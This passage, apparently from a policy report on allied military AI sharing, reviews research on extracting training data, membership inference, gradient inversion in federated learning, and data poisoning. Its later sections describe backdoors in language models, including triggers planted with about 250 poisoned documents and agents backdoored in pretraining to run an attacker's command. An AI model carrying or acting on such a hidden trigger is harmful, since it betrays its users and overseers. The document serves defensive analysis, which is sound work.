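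Later attacks reconstruct sharper images. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020) trained an image generator on public faces, then searched only among the realistic faces it could produce. An ally could do the same with its own photographs of warships. But the fine detail would come partly from the generator, so the ally may mistake details from its own photographs for its partner's data.

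Recovering actual training pictures is harder still. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) did so using only the networks' weights. The method relies on a mathematical result that, after long training, the weights of certain simple networks approach a weighted sum of contributions from individual training examples. The researchers searched for pictures whose contributions would add up to the weights they had, and many of the pictures they found closely matched real training pictures. However, their networks had learned from only about 500 tiny images. A detector trained on 5 million frames is a very different case, though one that a unit fine-tunes on a few hundred pictures of a new weapon is somewhat closer.

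### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. Russia, for example, has copies of all its own messages. If it could tell which of them were in an American training set, it would learn which radio links the Americans could read.

The strongest tests compare the model with others that the attacker builds himself. He trains many reference models on similar data, including the message in about half of them. He then measures how well each model predicts the message. The results form two overlapping groups, since models that saw the message usually predict it slightly better. When he measures the target model's error on the same message, he can calculate a likelihood ratio:

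likelihood ratio = probability of this error if the message was in the training data ÷ probability of this error if it was not

A ratio well above one is evidence that the target model saw the message. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) developed this test in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* and argued that researchers should judge it by how many training examples it finds while raising very few false alarms. On a standard set of small photographs, it found 8.4 per cent of the training pictures at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

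Numbers like these are easy to misread. Suppose that Russia tests 100,000 messages and believes that the Americans have 1 per cent of them, or 1,000. Its test detects 10 per cent of the messages in the training set and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of the rest. It will correctly flag 100 messages and wrongly flag 99 of the other 99,000. The chance that a flagged message was in the training set is therefore

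100 ÷ (100 + 99) ≈ 50 per cent

A positive result raises the probability that the Americans have the message from 1 per cent to about 50, which is a large gain for an intelligence service even though half of the positive results are wrong. If Russia had already put the probability at 50 per cent, a positive result would raise it to 99. A negative result lowers the probability only from 1 per cent to 0.9, because the test misses nine out of ten messages that are in the training data.

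Several flags on one radio link would be more informative than a single flag if their errors were independent. Russia could change the code without knowing exactly which messages the Americans had read.

For several years it was unclear whether such tests worked on language models, because training the reference models costs so much. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, trained 128 reference models for each test. Their models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights and were trained on web text. The attack did better than guessing, but in realistic conditions it ranked a random member above a random non-member less than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

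Hayes and colleagues also found that when they repeated the training with different random choices, the verdict on the same passage often changed. For many passages, it was no better than a coin toss. This is a serious problem for a spy who cares about one particular intercept, but less so for one who wants to know whether a partner has a large collection from the same source.

Fine-tuned models are easier targets. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a reference model on the target model's own output, so they did not need data similar to the training set. Their attack scored about 0.9 on the same ranking measure, compared with about 0.7 for earlier attacks. These results are not strictly comparable with those of Hayes and colleagues, because the models and data differ, but they fit the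 capacity calculation, in which a small dataset leaves much more capacity for each record.

### How far the results apply to defence models

The public experiments used novels, web pages and photographs. A classified archive differs from these in ways that both raise and lower the risk, but I expect the risk to be higher overall for language models fine-tuned on intelligence reports.

Specialised archives are small, and developers usually run through them several times during fine-tuning, so the model is trained repeatedly even on a report that appears in the archive only once. Ukraine's near-identical frames have a similar effect because they repeat almost the same content.

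Regular updates add another risk. If a ministry fine-tunes its model every month and sends each version to its allies, a partner can compare the new version with the old one. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020) showed in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* that this can reveal text added between two versions. The comparison narrows the partner's search from everything the model has learned to what changed in the past month. Partners who train a model jointly exchange changes far more often, and may be able to reconstruct inputs from those changes.

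Restricting access to a model lowers the risk that someone will extract its secret data. A model on a closed network has a limited number of named users with accounts, and administrators can record their questions. Outsiders cannot try millions of prompts, as researchers can with a public chatbot. But the protection weakens as the number of users grows. More than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, by the time of the War Department's announcement in May.

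False but plausible answers also protect secrets to some extent. A language model asked to name Norway's secret source may answer "Larsen" whether it has memorised that name or invented it. Researchers can check a suspected extract against the training data or the web, but a spy has no such way to check the name of a secret source.

Russian counterintelligence may still have other evidence. It could compare the model's answers with the shipyard's payroll and discard every name that is not on it. It could also put the same question to the public model that the ministry fine-tuned. If the public model gives a different name each time and the ministry's model keeps naming Larsen, the fine-tuning data are a likely reason. A false answer can also do harm, because the service may arrest Larsen anyway.

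A ministry can measure some of this before it releases a model. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed a method in *The Secret Sharer*: insert an invented secret into the training data, such as a random nine-digit number, and then check how probable the finished model finds it compared with all the other numbers of that length. They express the result as

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the inserted one)

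If the inserted number ranks first among a billion candidates, its exposure is about 30 bits, and an attacker who could search them all would find it. If it ranks in the middle, its exposure is about 1 bit and the model has revealed almost nothing. The ministry can insert some numbers once and others ten times to see how repetition affects exposure in its own model.

A good result in this test is reassuring only about the attacks the ministry tried and the kinds of secret it planted. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model, would also protect against attacks nobody has invented yet, though it would make the model somewhat less accurate.

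### Queries and captured weights

If an attacker can only send queries to a model, its owner can log the queries, limit their number, round the scores the model returns and close the attacker's account. None of these measures affects an attacker who has the model's weights, because he can run the model on his own machines for as long as he likes.

| Attack | With queries only | With the weights |
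|---|---|---|
| Training-data extraction | Attacker collects answers, subject to filters and limits | Attacker calculates the probability of any passage and can remove refusals by further training |
| Model inversion | Slow, and rounded scores can block it | Attacker calculates the slopes exactly |
| Membership inference | Needs scores, which the owner can hide | Attacker measures the error on any record exactly |

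A US Senate bill on advanced models supplied to the Pentagon would treat the theft of model weights as a security incident in itself, listing it under "covered incident", according to the text published by GovInfo.

The weights that Russian troops might recover from a Ukrainian drone are more exposed than those in any other arrangement between allies, but they probably hold few pictures that anyone could extract. Morris and colleagues measured a storage capacity of 3.6 bits per weight in language models, which is only a rough guide for a drone's detector. At that rate, a detector with 10 million weights could store 4.5 megabytes, enough for about 45 compressed photographs of 100 kilobytes each if it stored nothing else. Spread over 5 million training frames, that capacity is about 7 bits per frame, while each such photograph takes up 800,000 bits.

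The captured detector would be more useful to Russia in ways that don't require recovering any training frames. Its list of labels would show which vehicles Ukraine wants to find, and Russian engineers could test camouflage against the detector until they found a pattern it missed.

An enemy is less likely to get hold of a language model fine-tuned on intelligence reports than a model that flies over enemy territory, because the language model will normally sit in a guarded headquarters. But it has far more capacity to store each document, and its output is text that can contain names, places and dates. An intruder who copied it from one partner's network could question it for years, and the ministry that supplied the reports could neither see the questions nor withdraw the model.

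## Does exchanging models instead of data keep an ally's secrets?

An ally that will not hand over its recordings can train a model on them at home and send its partners only the model. Federated learning repeats this exchange many times so that several states can build one model together. A thief who breaks into one partner's network therefore finds none of the others' files there. But each partner calculates the model updates it sends from its secret data, and researchers have shown since 2019 that someone who receives an update can sometimes reconstruct that data from it.

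### One round of joint training

Suppose that Norway, Britain and the United States want to train a model to recognise Russian ships, and an American server coordinates the work. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, divide each round into local training, communication and aggregation. The server sends the current weights to all three navies. Each navy trains the model on its own photographs for one or more steps and returns its new weights. The server then averages them, usually giving more influence to partners with more data:

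new shared weights = sum over all partners of (partner's share of the photographs × partner's weights)

If Norway has 50,000 photographs, Britain 30,000 and the United States 20,000, their shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The server sends out the average, and the partners repeat the round until the model stops improving.

The server receives each navy's weights separately, while a navy normally receives only the average. Security therefore depends partly on who runs the server, which in a small group may well be one of the partners.

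### The case for coalitions

Verma, Calo and colleagues (2019) made the military case for this method in *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations*, within a research programme funded by the US Army Research Laboratory and the British defence ministry. They wrote that allies would exchange models instead of data when recordings were too large to send or could reveal sensitive details of the equipment that made them. The second reason fits sonar recordings well.

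Allies differ in how they label and collect data. One navy may file a ship under "frigate" and another under "escort", so the programme's software generates rules that translate each partner's labels into a common set. Each partner's data may also cover only some conditions. Verma and colleagues illustrated this with three sites that measure the same electronic component under different conditions. Averaging the models trained at each site gave a poor fit to the component's true behaviour. The fit improved when the sites exchanged a few samples, or when the software used each model only for the conditions it had been trained on.

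Partners also trust one another to different degrees. In the proposed system, each can set minimum levels for a contribution's quality, its usefulness and the trustworthiness of its source, and reject whatever falls short. For shared training data, the paper derives a simple test. More data help if they increase the number of correct examples:

new total × (1 − new error rate) > old total × (1 − old error rate)

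If Norway has 10,000 photographs and 2 per cent are mislabelled, 9,800 are labelled correctly. If British photographs bring the total to 16,000 and 5 per cent are mislabelled, 15,200 are labelled correctly, so Norway gains from the exchange. The test assumes that errors are few, and it does not protect against a partner that deliberately corrupts its contribution.

These rules control what a partner accepts but do little to limit what it discloses, and the design requires some disclosure. Before training starts, each partner's software reports statistics about its local data to the server, and some versions also request a small sample of the data. The statistics alone could reveal where a navy patrols.

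### How an update reveals its input

The simplest leak comes from a linear layer, a part of a model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant called the bias. With three inputs and one output, it calculates

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Training first works out the error e, which is how much the model's loss would change if this output were slightly larger. Raising w₁ by a tiny amount raises the output by x₁ times that amount, while raising b raises the output by the amount itself. The slopes that training uses, which researchers call gradients, are therefore

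gradient for weight i = e × xᵢ

gradient for the bias = e

Anyone who has both the weight gradient and the bias gradient can divide the first by the second to get xᵢ. Suppose the input is (3, 1, 2) and the error is 0.5. The weight gradients are then (1.5, 0.5, 1) and the bias gradient is 0.5, so dividing gives (3, 1, 2), the exact input. If the partner takes one training step and sends its new weights instead of the gradients, the attacker can divide the changes in the same way, because the step size cancels out.

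Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues proved in *Inverting Gradients* (2020) that this works whatever layers follow the linear one, as long as the error is not zero. Image models rarely start with a linear layer, but a model that identifies radars from a short list of measurements, such as frequency and pulse length, might well do so.

One proposed defence is to leave out the bias. *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning with Convolutional Variational Bottlenecks* (2023) reports that this blocks the division and hardly reduces accuracy. But the weight gradients in the example still have the ratio 3 : 1 : 2. If the input were a photograph, the attacker would recover the picture but not its brightness.

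Averaging gradients over several records protects them better. If we add a second input, (0, 4, 2), with an error of 0.25, the average weight gradients become (0.75, 0.75, 0.75) and the average bias gradient becomes 0.375. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (2, 2, 2), which matches neither input. Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025) show in *Cutting Through Privacy* that the result is always a weighted mixture of the inputs, where each input's weight is its error divided by the sum of the errors. Here the weights are two thirds and one third.

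Many layers set negative outputs to zero, and a record whose output becomes zero adds nothing to the gradients for that output. If only one record in a batch has a nonzero value at some output, the attacker can still recover that record exactly. According to Diana and colleagues, the best method of this kind that does not interfere with training recovers whole batches of up to 25 records.

### Guessing the picture behind an update

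Most image models are too complicated for simple division, so attackers use gradient inversion. As in model inversion, the attacker starts with a random picture and adjusts its pixels step by step. Here, though, he tries to make the gradients that the picture produces in the shared model match those the partner sent. Geiping and colleagues measured the difference by the angle between the two sets of gradients:

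mismatch = 1 − cosine of the angle

After thousands of repetitions, the picture may resemble the one the partner used. Researchers recovered recognisable photographs from a trained network of 152 layers, although the results varied greatly. Some animals were clear but were in the wrong place or appeared twice, and a black swan was almost unrecognisable. The researchers also recovered a few pictures from a batch of 100.

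Large batches make the attack harder because many different sets of pictures can produce nearly the same average gradient. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* that a limit on the attacker's error grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. Going from one picture to 64 multiplies the relevant term in that limit by eight, and going from 32 × 32 pixels to 224 × 224 multiplies it by seven. The proof assumes that the gradient mismatch varies much more smoothly than it does in real networks, but their experiments showed the same trend.

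It also helps protect the data if the partner runs several training steps locally before sending an update. The weights change after each step, so the partner calculates each gradient with a slightly different model, and the coordinator sees only the total change. Guo and colleagues found that this by itself resisted attacks that rely on matching gradients.

Exchanging models instead of data may not stop every attack. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested image models in which partners train only a small set of added weights. Each partner had 16 pictures and took two to eight training steps before sending its update. One attack that uses an image generator worked better when partners took more steps. But the pictures were tiny, and Guo and colleagues found that attacks on this kind of fine-tuning failed at high resolution.

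*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test for military target detection. The test covered three object detectors and gave the attacker large advantages, including only one picture per update and knowledge of its labels. In normal training, the attacks on all three detectors produced noise or faint colour. One detector, YOLOv8-nano, revealed a faint picture when the partner trained it in a mode meant for use after training. Among five modern image classifiers, only one leaked a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second picture to the batch stopped the leak.

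Five of the seven researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a company that sells federated-learning software, but they improved the attack before testing it and published their code. The study's main weakness is that they tried only one picture in each setting. They also excluded attackers who have an image generator trained on similar data, which an ally might have. They warn that small networks working on low-resolution pictures resemble the ones they found vulnerable. Networks that process thermal images from a cheap drone could fall into that group.

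*CENSOR* (2025) repeated five leading attacks and concluded that the danger is mostly during the first few passes through the training data. Partners should therefore be safer if they start from a model already trained on public pictures.

For a detector like Ukraine's, which learns from millions of frames, gradient inversion by a coordinator that follows the rules looks like a small risk. Overestimating this risk can also stop joint projects. Valadi and colleagues describe two Swedish healthcare providers that trained a joint model to predict which heart patients would return to hospital. The project ended after the data protection authority concluded that one participant might reconstruct another's private information from the weights.

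### When the coordinator cheats

All these tests assume that the coordinator sends the genuine shared model. A dishonest coordinator can send weights designed to make the partner's update more revealing.

In an attack developed by Diana and colleagues, the coordinator adjusts the model between rounds so that two successive updates differ by the contribution of a single record, then recovers that record by division. They perfectly reconstructed batches of up to 4,096 records, including tables as well as pictures, knowing only the range of values in the partner's data. The attack takes many rounds and works only if the partner calculates each update from its whole dataset in one step.

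Partners can inspect the model before training on it. Guo and colleagues consider attacks by dishonest coordinators impractical because the changes to the model are easy to detect. Their argument is most convincing when the coordinator has to add an unusual layer. *ARES* (2026) presents an attack that works on large batches without altering the model's structure, so a partner that checks only the structure would miss it. The partner would also have to examine the weights, which change legitimately in every round.

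An intruder who controls the coordinator's server, or who can alter messages on the way to a partner, could cheat just as the coordinator's government could.

### Learning where a partner's images come from

Suppose the American coordinator uses property inference to find out whether most of Norway's ship photographs come from the Barents Sea, which would show where Norwegian aircraft patrol. Its staff collect their own photographs from the Barents Sea and from elsewhere. They calculate the updates that the current shared model produces for batches of each kind, and train a small second model to tell those updates apart. They then apply the second model to Norway's update. The same method might reveal which sensor took most of the photographs, since cameras differ in sharpness and noise.

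*Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* (Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2024) tested this on five public collections of tables, speech and faces. In one test, the attacker inferred people's ethnicity while the shared model was learning to estimate their ages. With 1,000 reference records and updates from many rounds, the attack scored 0.92 on a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5. When the attacker inferred gender in the test on census records, 100 reference records were enough for a similar score.

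Larger batches made the attack more accurate, whereas they make gradient inversion less accurate. Averaging removes the differences between individual pictures but keeps what they have in common. Norway can therefore hide a single photograph by training on more at once, but this may reveal more clearly where the photographs come from.

Repeated updates also help the attacker. Suppose each update Norway sends is twice as likely if most of Norway's pictures came from the Barents Sea as it would be otherwise. If the attacker starts from even odds, ten independent updates would raise them to 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. Updates from the same archive are not fully independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but Li and colleagues found that attacks using many rounds usually worked better than attacks using any single round.

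The easiest tests may exaggerate the danger, because every record in a batch shared the property. In a harder test, the attack had to identify what share of a batch had the property, from six possible answers, and it still scored between 0.76 and 0.95. The models and images were also small, but an ally may well have the reference photographs this attack needs.

Most simple defences failed once the attacker knew about them. Li and colleagues deleted all but the largest 1 per cent of the numbers in each update, which defeated an attacker who did not know about the deletion. An attacker who did know had an advantage of 0.78, compared with 0.94 without any defence, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is always being right. Only differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise, reduced the informed attacker's advantage to almost nothing, and it made the model less accurate. A better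 attack overcame that level of noise, and stopping it took 15 times as much noise.

### What an ordinary partner can learn

A partner that does not run the server usually sees only the average. With two partners that have equal shares, however, it can recover the other's weights by subtraction:

other partner's weights = 2 × shared weights − own weights

Most allied sharing is between two governments. In that case, each partner can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's, which gives it the same view as an honest coordinator. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates, does not prevent this. In a larger group, a partner that subtracts its own update is left with a mixture of all the others.

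That mixture can still reveal whether someone in the group has data on a particular subject. In *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022) used handwriting samples spread over several organisations. Their attacker measured how well the shared model predicted a person's writing after each round, and inferred whether any organisation had trained on that person's samples. The attacker needed other samples by the same person, but not the ones used in training. Federated training exposed people about as much as putting all the data in one place.

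A navy could use this attack with its own recordings of a Russian submarine to test whether a partner had recorded the same boat. The attack worked less well on a second dataset of very similar subjects, so submarines of the same class might be hard to tell apart.

*United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks that follow a model through training to find out whether it learned from a particular picture. With ten partners and no defence, the attacks scored between 0.65 and 0.89 on the ranking measure. When only some partners protected their updates, those partners' pictures could become easier to distinguish from the unprotected partners' pictures. Two of the ten then defended themselves together by training on fewer of their pictures in each round and adding noise that cancelled out between them. This reduced the scores to between 0.50 and 0.58 and lowered the model's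 accuracy by about one percentage point.

A partner can also interfere with training to find out whether another participant has a particular record. The 2024 survey by Bai and colleagues describes an attack in which a participant deliberately makes the shared model worse at predicting that record. If the other participant has the record, its next round of training improves the prediction again.

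The table shows what each position allows. A dishonest coordinator is one that sends out altered models.

| Attack | Coordinator that follows the rules | Dishonest coordinator | Ordinary partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing inputs | Small batches, rarely from modern image models | Batches of thousands in simple networks | By subtraction, in a group of two |
| Property inference | About each partner | About each partner | About the other partners combined |
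| Membership inference | Yes, and can often tell which partner has the record | Yes, with more accuracy | Yes, but usually not which partner has it |

### Sharing summaries instead of models

Allies could also exchange coresets, which are small weighted summaries of their data, and train a model on those. *Sharing Models or Coresets* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which had the same American and British military sponsors, compared this method with exchanging models. The study used two datasets, one recording which places people had visited and the other what people had bought, and split each between two sites. The coresets combined averages of similar records with some real records chosen at random.

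The attacker could read everything the sites sent and already knew part of the training data. He then used membership inference to judge whether other records were also in the training data, a task where guessing is right 50 per cent of the time.

| Data | What the sites shared | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy | Numbers sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Models, 33 rounds | 65.9% | 57.4% | 20 million |
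| Places | Coreset of 1,500 records | 65.0% | 55% | 0.7 million |
| Places | Models, 100 rounds | 70% | 73.8% | 60 million |
| Places | Coreset of 3,000 records | 70% | 100% | 1.4 million |
| Purchases | Models, 30 rounds | 79.8% | 59.8% | 158 million |
| Purchases | Coreset of 15,000 records | 78.4% | 51% | 9 million |
| Purchases | Models, 100 rounds | 83.4% | 72.0% | 527 million |
| Purchases | Coreset of 30,000 records | 83.4% | 100% | 18 million |

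The coreset matched the best accuracy only when it was as large as the training set, so sharing it meant sharing the data. A smaller coreset leaked slightly less than federated learning and needed far less communication, but the resulting model was a few percentage points less accurate. At four bytes per number, the sites would send 36 megabytes for the smaller purchase coreset and about 630 megabytes for the comparable model, a difference that matters over a military radio link.

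The attack figures for coresets exclude the real records that a coreset discloses outright. The smaller purchase coreset included 5,000 real records, one in six of the training set, and the attack accuracy of 51 per cent applies only to the rest. Lu and colleagues also tried a version made entirely of averages. It lowered the model's accuracy to 75 per cent, and the attack was right 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for federated learning at the same model accuracy.

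An average can reveal the records behind it. If an unusual record has no close neighbours, it may be the only one in its group, and the average is then the record itself. An ally could therefore receive the only recording of a new submarine unchanged.

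## Can poisoned data from one partner harm the others?

When allies train a model together, every partner's copy depends on data from all of them. False records from one partner can therefore cause errors in the others' copies, whether the allies pool their files or exchange updates through federated learning. Such records can also make the model reveal more about the other partners' data.

### How a backdoor enters a shared model

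Suppose that Britain, Norway and the United States jointly train a model to recognise ships, and that an intruder gets into one partner's photo archive. He finds photos of frigates with an unusual stripe on the hull and changes their labels to "trawler". During training, these photos push the model's weights towards "trawler" whenever the stripe appears, while all the other frigate photos push them towards "frigate". The model therefore recognises ordinary frigates but labels striped ones as trawlers. The stripe is now the trigger of a backdoor, and Russia can disguise a frigate from the model by painting the stripe on its hull.

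In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor of this kind in a small network that reads handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the corner of 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. After training, the network read these digits as 7 almost every time they had the patch.

Some attackers only want to make a model worse, for example by changing labels at random. Partners are more likely to notice this damage than a backdoor, because it shows up in ordinary tests.

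A false training record can do wider harm than a false report, which misleads only the people who read it and carries markings that show who sent it. The training record can affect every partner's copy of the model, and nothing in the model's answers identifies the source. Each partner therefore depends on how carefully the weakest member collects and stores its data. Even if Britain guards its own archive perfectly, the model it uses could contain a backdoor that came from a labelling contractor in another country.

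Poisoned data is harder to trace when partners exchange model updates instead of files, because each partner's data stays private, including a dishonest partner's. Hershkovitz (2026) points out in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), that a participant in federated learning can send poisoned updates without exposing the data behind them.

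### False scenes and altered files

An enemy can poison allied data without access to an allied computer. Suppose Russia places inflatable missile launchers near the front, and Ukrainian staff label the drone footage of them as real launchers. The footage is authentic, but a model trained on it learns to report inflatable launchers as real ones. Russia can put decoys where drones will film them, but it cannot choose which frames the staff select or how they label them. A different kind of evidence, such as a thermal image that shows no engine heat, may expose the decoy.

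Forged material online can reach defence systems through collections of open-source intelligence. It can also get into the web text that companies use to train the commercial models that ministries later fine-tune. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a forged comment would get that far. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 web pages. In simulations, text-extraction software kept 71.9 per cent of the comments they inserted, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting pages passed the usual quality filters. The chance of success for a page chosen at random is therefore

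0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13 per cent

An attacker who wanted 250 forged pages in the training data would have to try nearly 200,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

The forgeries also have to change what the finished model does. Graf and colleagues trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models learned this preference. They then used clean data to train the models to act as assistants. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one ten times as large kept less than 15 per cent.

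An insider, supplier or intruder with access to a partner's system has much more control. They can choose which records to change, add as many as they need and set the records' labels. But they need that access, their changes may appear in logs, and the partner can find the changes by comparing the archive with untouched originals.

### How many documents does a poisoner need?

Earlier research on poisoning during pretraining, the initial training of a language model on a large body of text, usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data. Under that assumption, larger models would be safer because they are trained on more data, so the attacker would have to forge more documents.

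Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random words. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

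The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

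An alliance therefore cannot count on honest partners' data to dilute a dishonest partner's. In the earlier example of an archive of 200,000 documents, 250 poisoned reports would be one in 800. Poisoning a real intelligence model could take more or fewer reports. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed.

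The main limit of the 2025 experiments is that the behaviour was simple, since gibberish is easy to teach and notice. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made models switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

More recent work shows that a complex backdoor can survive further training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text so that an AI agent would run an attacker's command when it met a trigger, then gave it such training. Their largest model, which had 4 billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93 per cent of the test tasks with one trigger, and on 11 per cent with another. The attack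 used about 100 million poisoned tokens, some 240 times as many as the gibberish attack, though a few attacks still worked with 500,000.

### When clean data strengthens a poison

An alliance might screen a new partner's data by training a test model on that data alone and accepting the data if the model behaves well. Clarke and colleagues showed in November 2026 how this screening can fail.

Clarke and colleagues instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but they carried faint statistical traces of the model that wrote them. A fresh copy of the model, trained on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in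 German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that did not.

They explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with the task of writing numbers, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German, and it mostly links German to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the German influence. They rule out the task, which leaves the name. In a simplified model, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

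share = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. If a is 50 and c is 1,500, which are illustrative values, the share is 3 per cent with 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76 per cent when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added.

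The same thing happened with the handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues had never poisoned the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, and at first the network read only 9.8 per cent of them as 7 when they had the patch. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, the share rose to 60.5 per cent.

This effect can occur in pooled data because allies contribute similar material from different sources. Any feature found only in one partner's records, such as a camera watermark or a REL TO line, could act as the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing the data, but they have not tested this. Allies could keep release markings in a separate register during training, linked to each record by a file number.

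The experiments used small models, and the clean data had to resemble the poisoned data. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions made the German answers disappear. Still, partners need to test the mixture they will train on, as well as each contribution.

### Poisoning that exposes other partners' records

Poisoning can also help an ally spy on its partners' data. Suppose that Britain has a photograph of a Russian submarine and wants to know whether Norway put the same photograph into the shared training set. Britain adds several copies with the wrong label. If Norway's correctly labelled copy is also in the set, it counteracts the wrong labels, and the trained model gives the correct label a noticeably higher score than it would without that copy.

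*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) tested this on small photographs. For one picture of a ship, the model gave the correct label a score of at least 99.98 per cent whether or not the picture was in the training data. With 16 mislabelled copies added, the score was between 0.4 and 28.5 per cent when the original was in the data and at most 2.4 per cent when it was not.

With eight mislabelled copies per target, membership inference found 59 per cent of the targets that were in the training data, compared with 7 per cent without poisoning. The false-alarm rate was 0.1 per cent in both cases. If Britain thought there was a 1 per cent chance that Norway had contributed the photograph, a positive result would raise that chance to 41 per cent without poisoning and 86 per cent with it.

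The attack helped most with ordinary records, which are normally the hardest to detect. Tramèr and colleagues also hid six-digit numbers in a language model's training text. Finding a number typically took 9,018 guesses, but only 230 after they added 64 sentences of their own to the text.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested two parties that each supply half the data. The dishonest party gave all its pictures the same label, which raised the detection rate across the other party's records from 9 to 16 per cent, again with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Encrypting the joint training does not prevent this, because the dishonest party follows the protocol and only chooses bad data. But this attack is hard to overlook, because half the dataset has the same label. Even the attack on a single record requires Britain to submit several copies of the targeted photograph, which the researchers did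 not try to disguise. A search for duplicates could expose the attack and show Norway which photograph Britain was targeting.

Training software can limit how much any one example affects the model. When Tramèr and colleagues capped each example's error, adding more than one mislabelled copy made the attack less effective at low false-alarm rates, but membership inference without poisoning still worked well. A much stricter cap reduced unpoisoned membership inference almost to chance but lowered the model's accuracy from 91 to 87 per cent. Poisoning then helped again, making the attack up to three times as effective. Differential privacy still applies when some of the data is poisoned, because it limits each example's effect whatever else is in the dataset.

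The problem persists in newer kinds of model that receive their examples with each query instead of through training. *TabPATE* (2026) found that twenty mislabelled copies of a record raised the average score of membership inference, which tries to determine whether a record is in the data, from 0.73 to 0.96 on the ranking measure.

### Pretrained models that store their users' data

A supplier can also steal data from an ally that fine-tunes the supplier's model. Suppose that an American company gives Norway a pretrained model, Norway fine-tunes it on secret reports, and the company later obtains the new weights during maintenance. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that the company could have altered the original model so that fine-tuning would store some of those reports in the weights.

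They built traps into the model, each of which reacts to very few inputs. When an input activates a trap, the training step changes the trap's weights by

old weights − new weights = step size × error × input

The training step that changes the trap's weights also switches the trap off, so later training doesn't change them again. When fine-tuning is over, the attacker, who knows the old weights, can work out the input from the difference between the old and new weights. A dishonest coordinator can use the same relationship to recover inputs from updates.

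Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from image and text models, including recognisable photographs and nearly exact copies of sentences. Their method requires the victim to retrain all the model's weights, but many organisations train only a small set of added weights. It also reduced the model's accuracy, though a supplier could hide the loss by starting from a better model.

A weak form of differential privacy does not stop such a supplier. The strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon. Apart from a small allowance for failure, a single record can change the probability of any result by a factor of up to e^epsilon, which is about 3,000 at an epsilon of 8. Developers have accepted such loose limits because ordinary attacks reveal much less than the limit permits. Feng and Tramèr got close to the limit with a tampered model, so a ministry that does not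 trust its supplier needs a much smaller epsilon.

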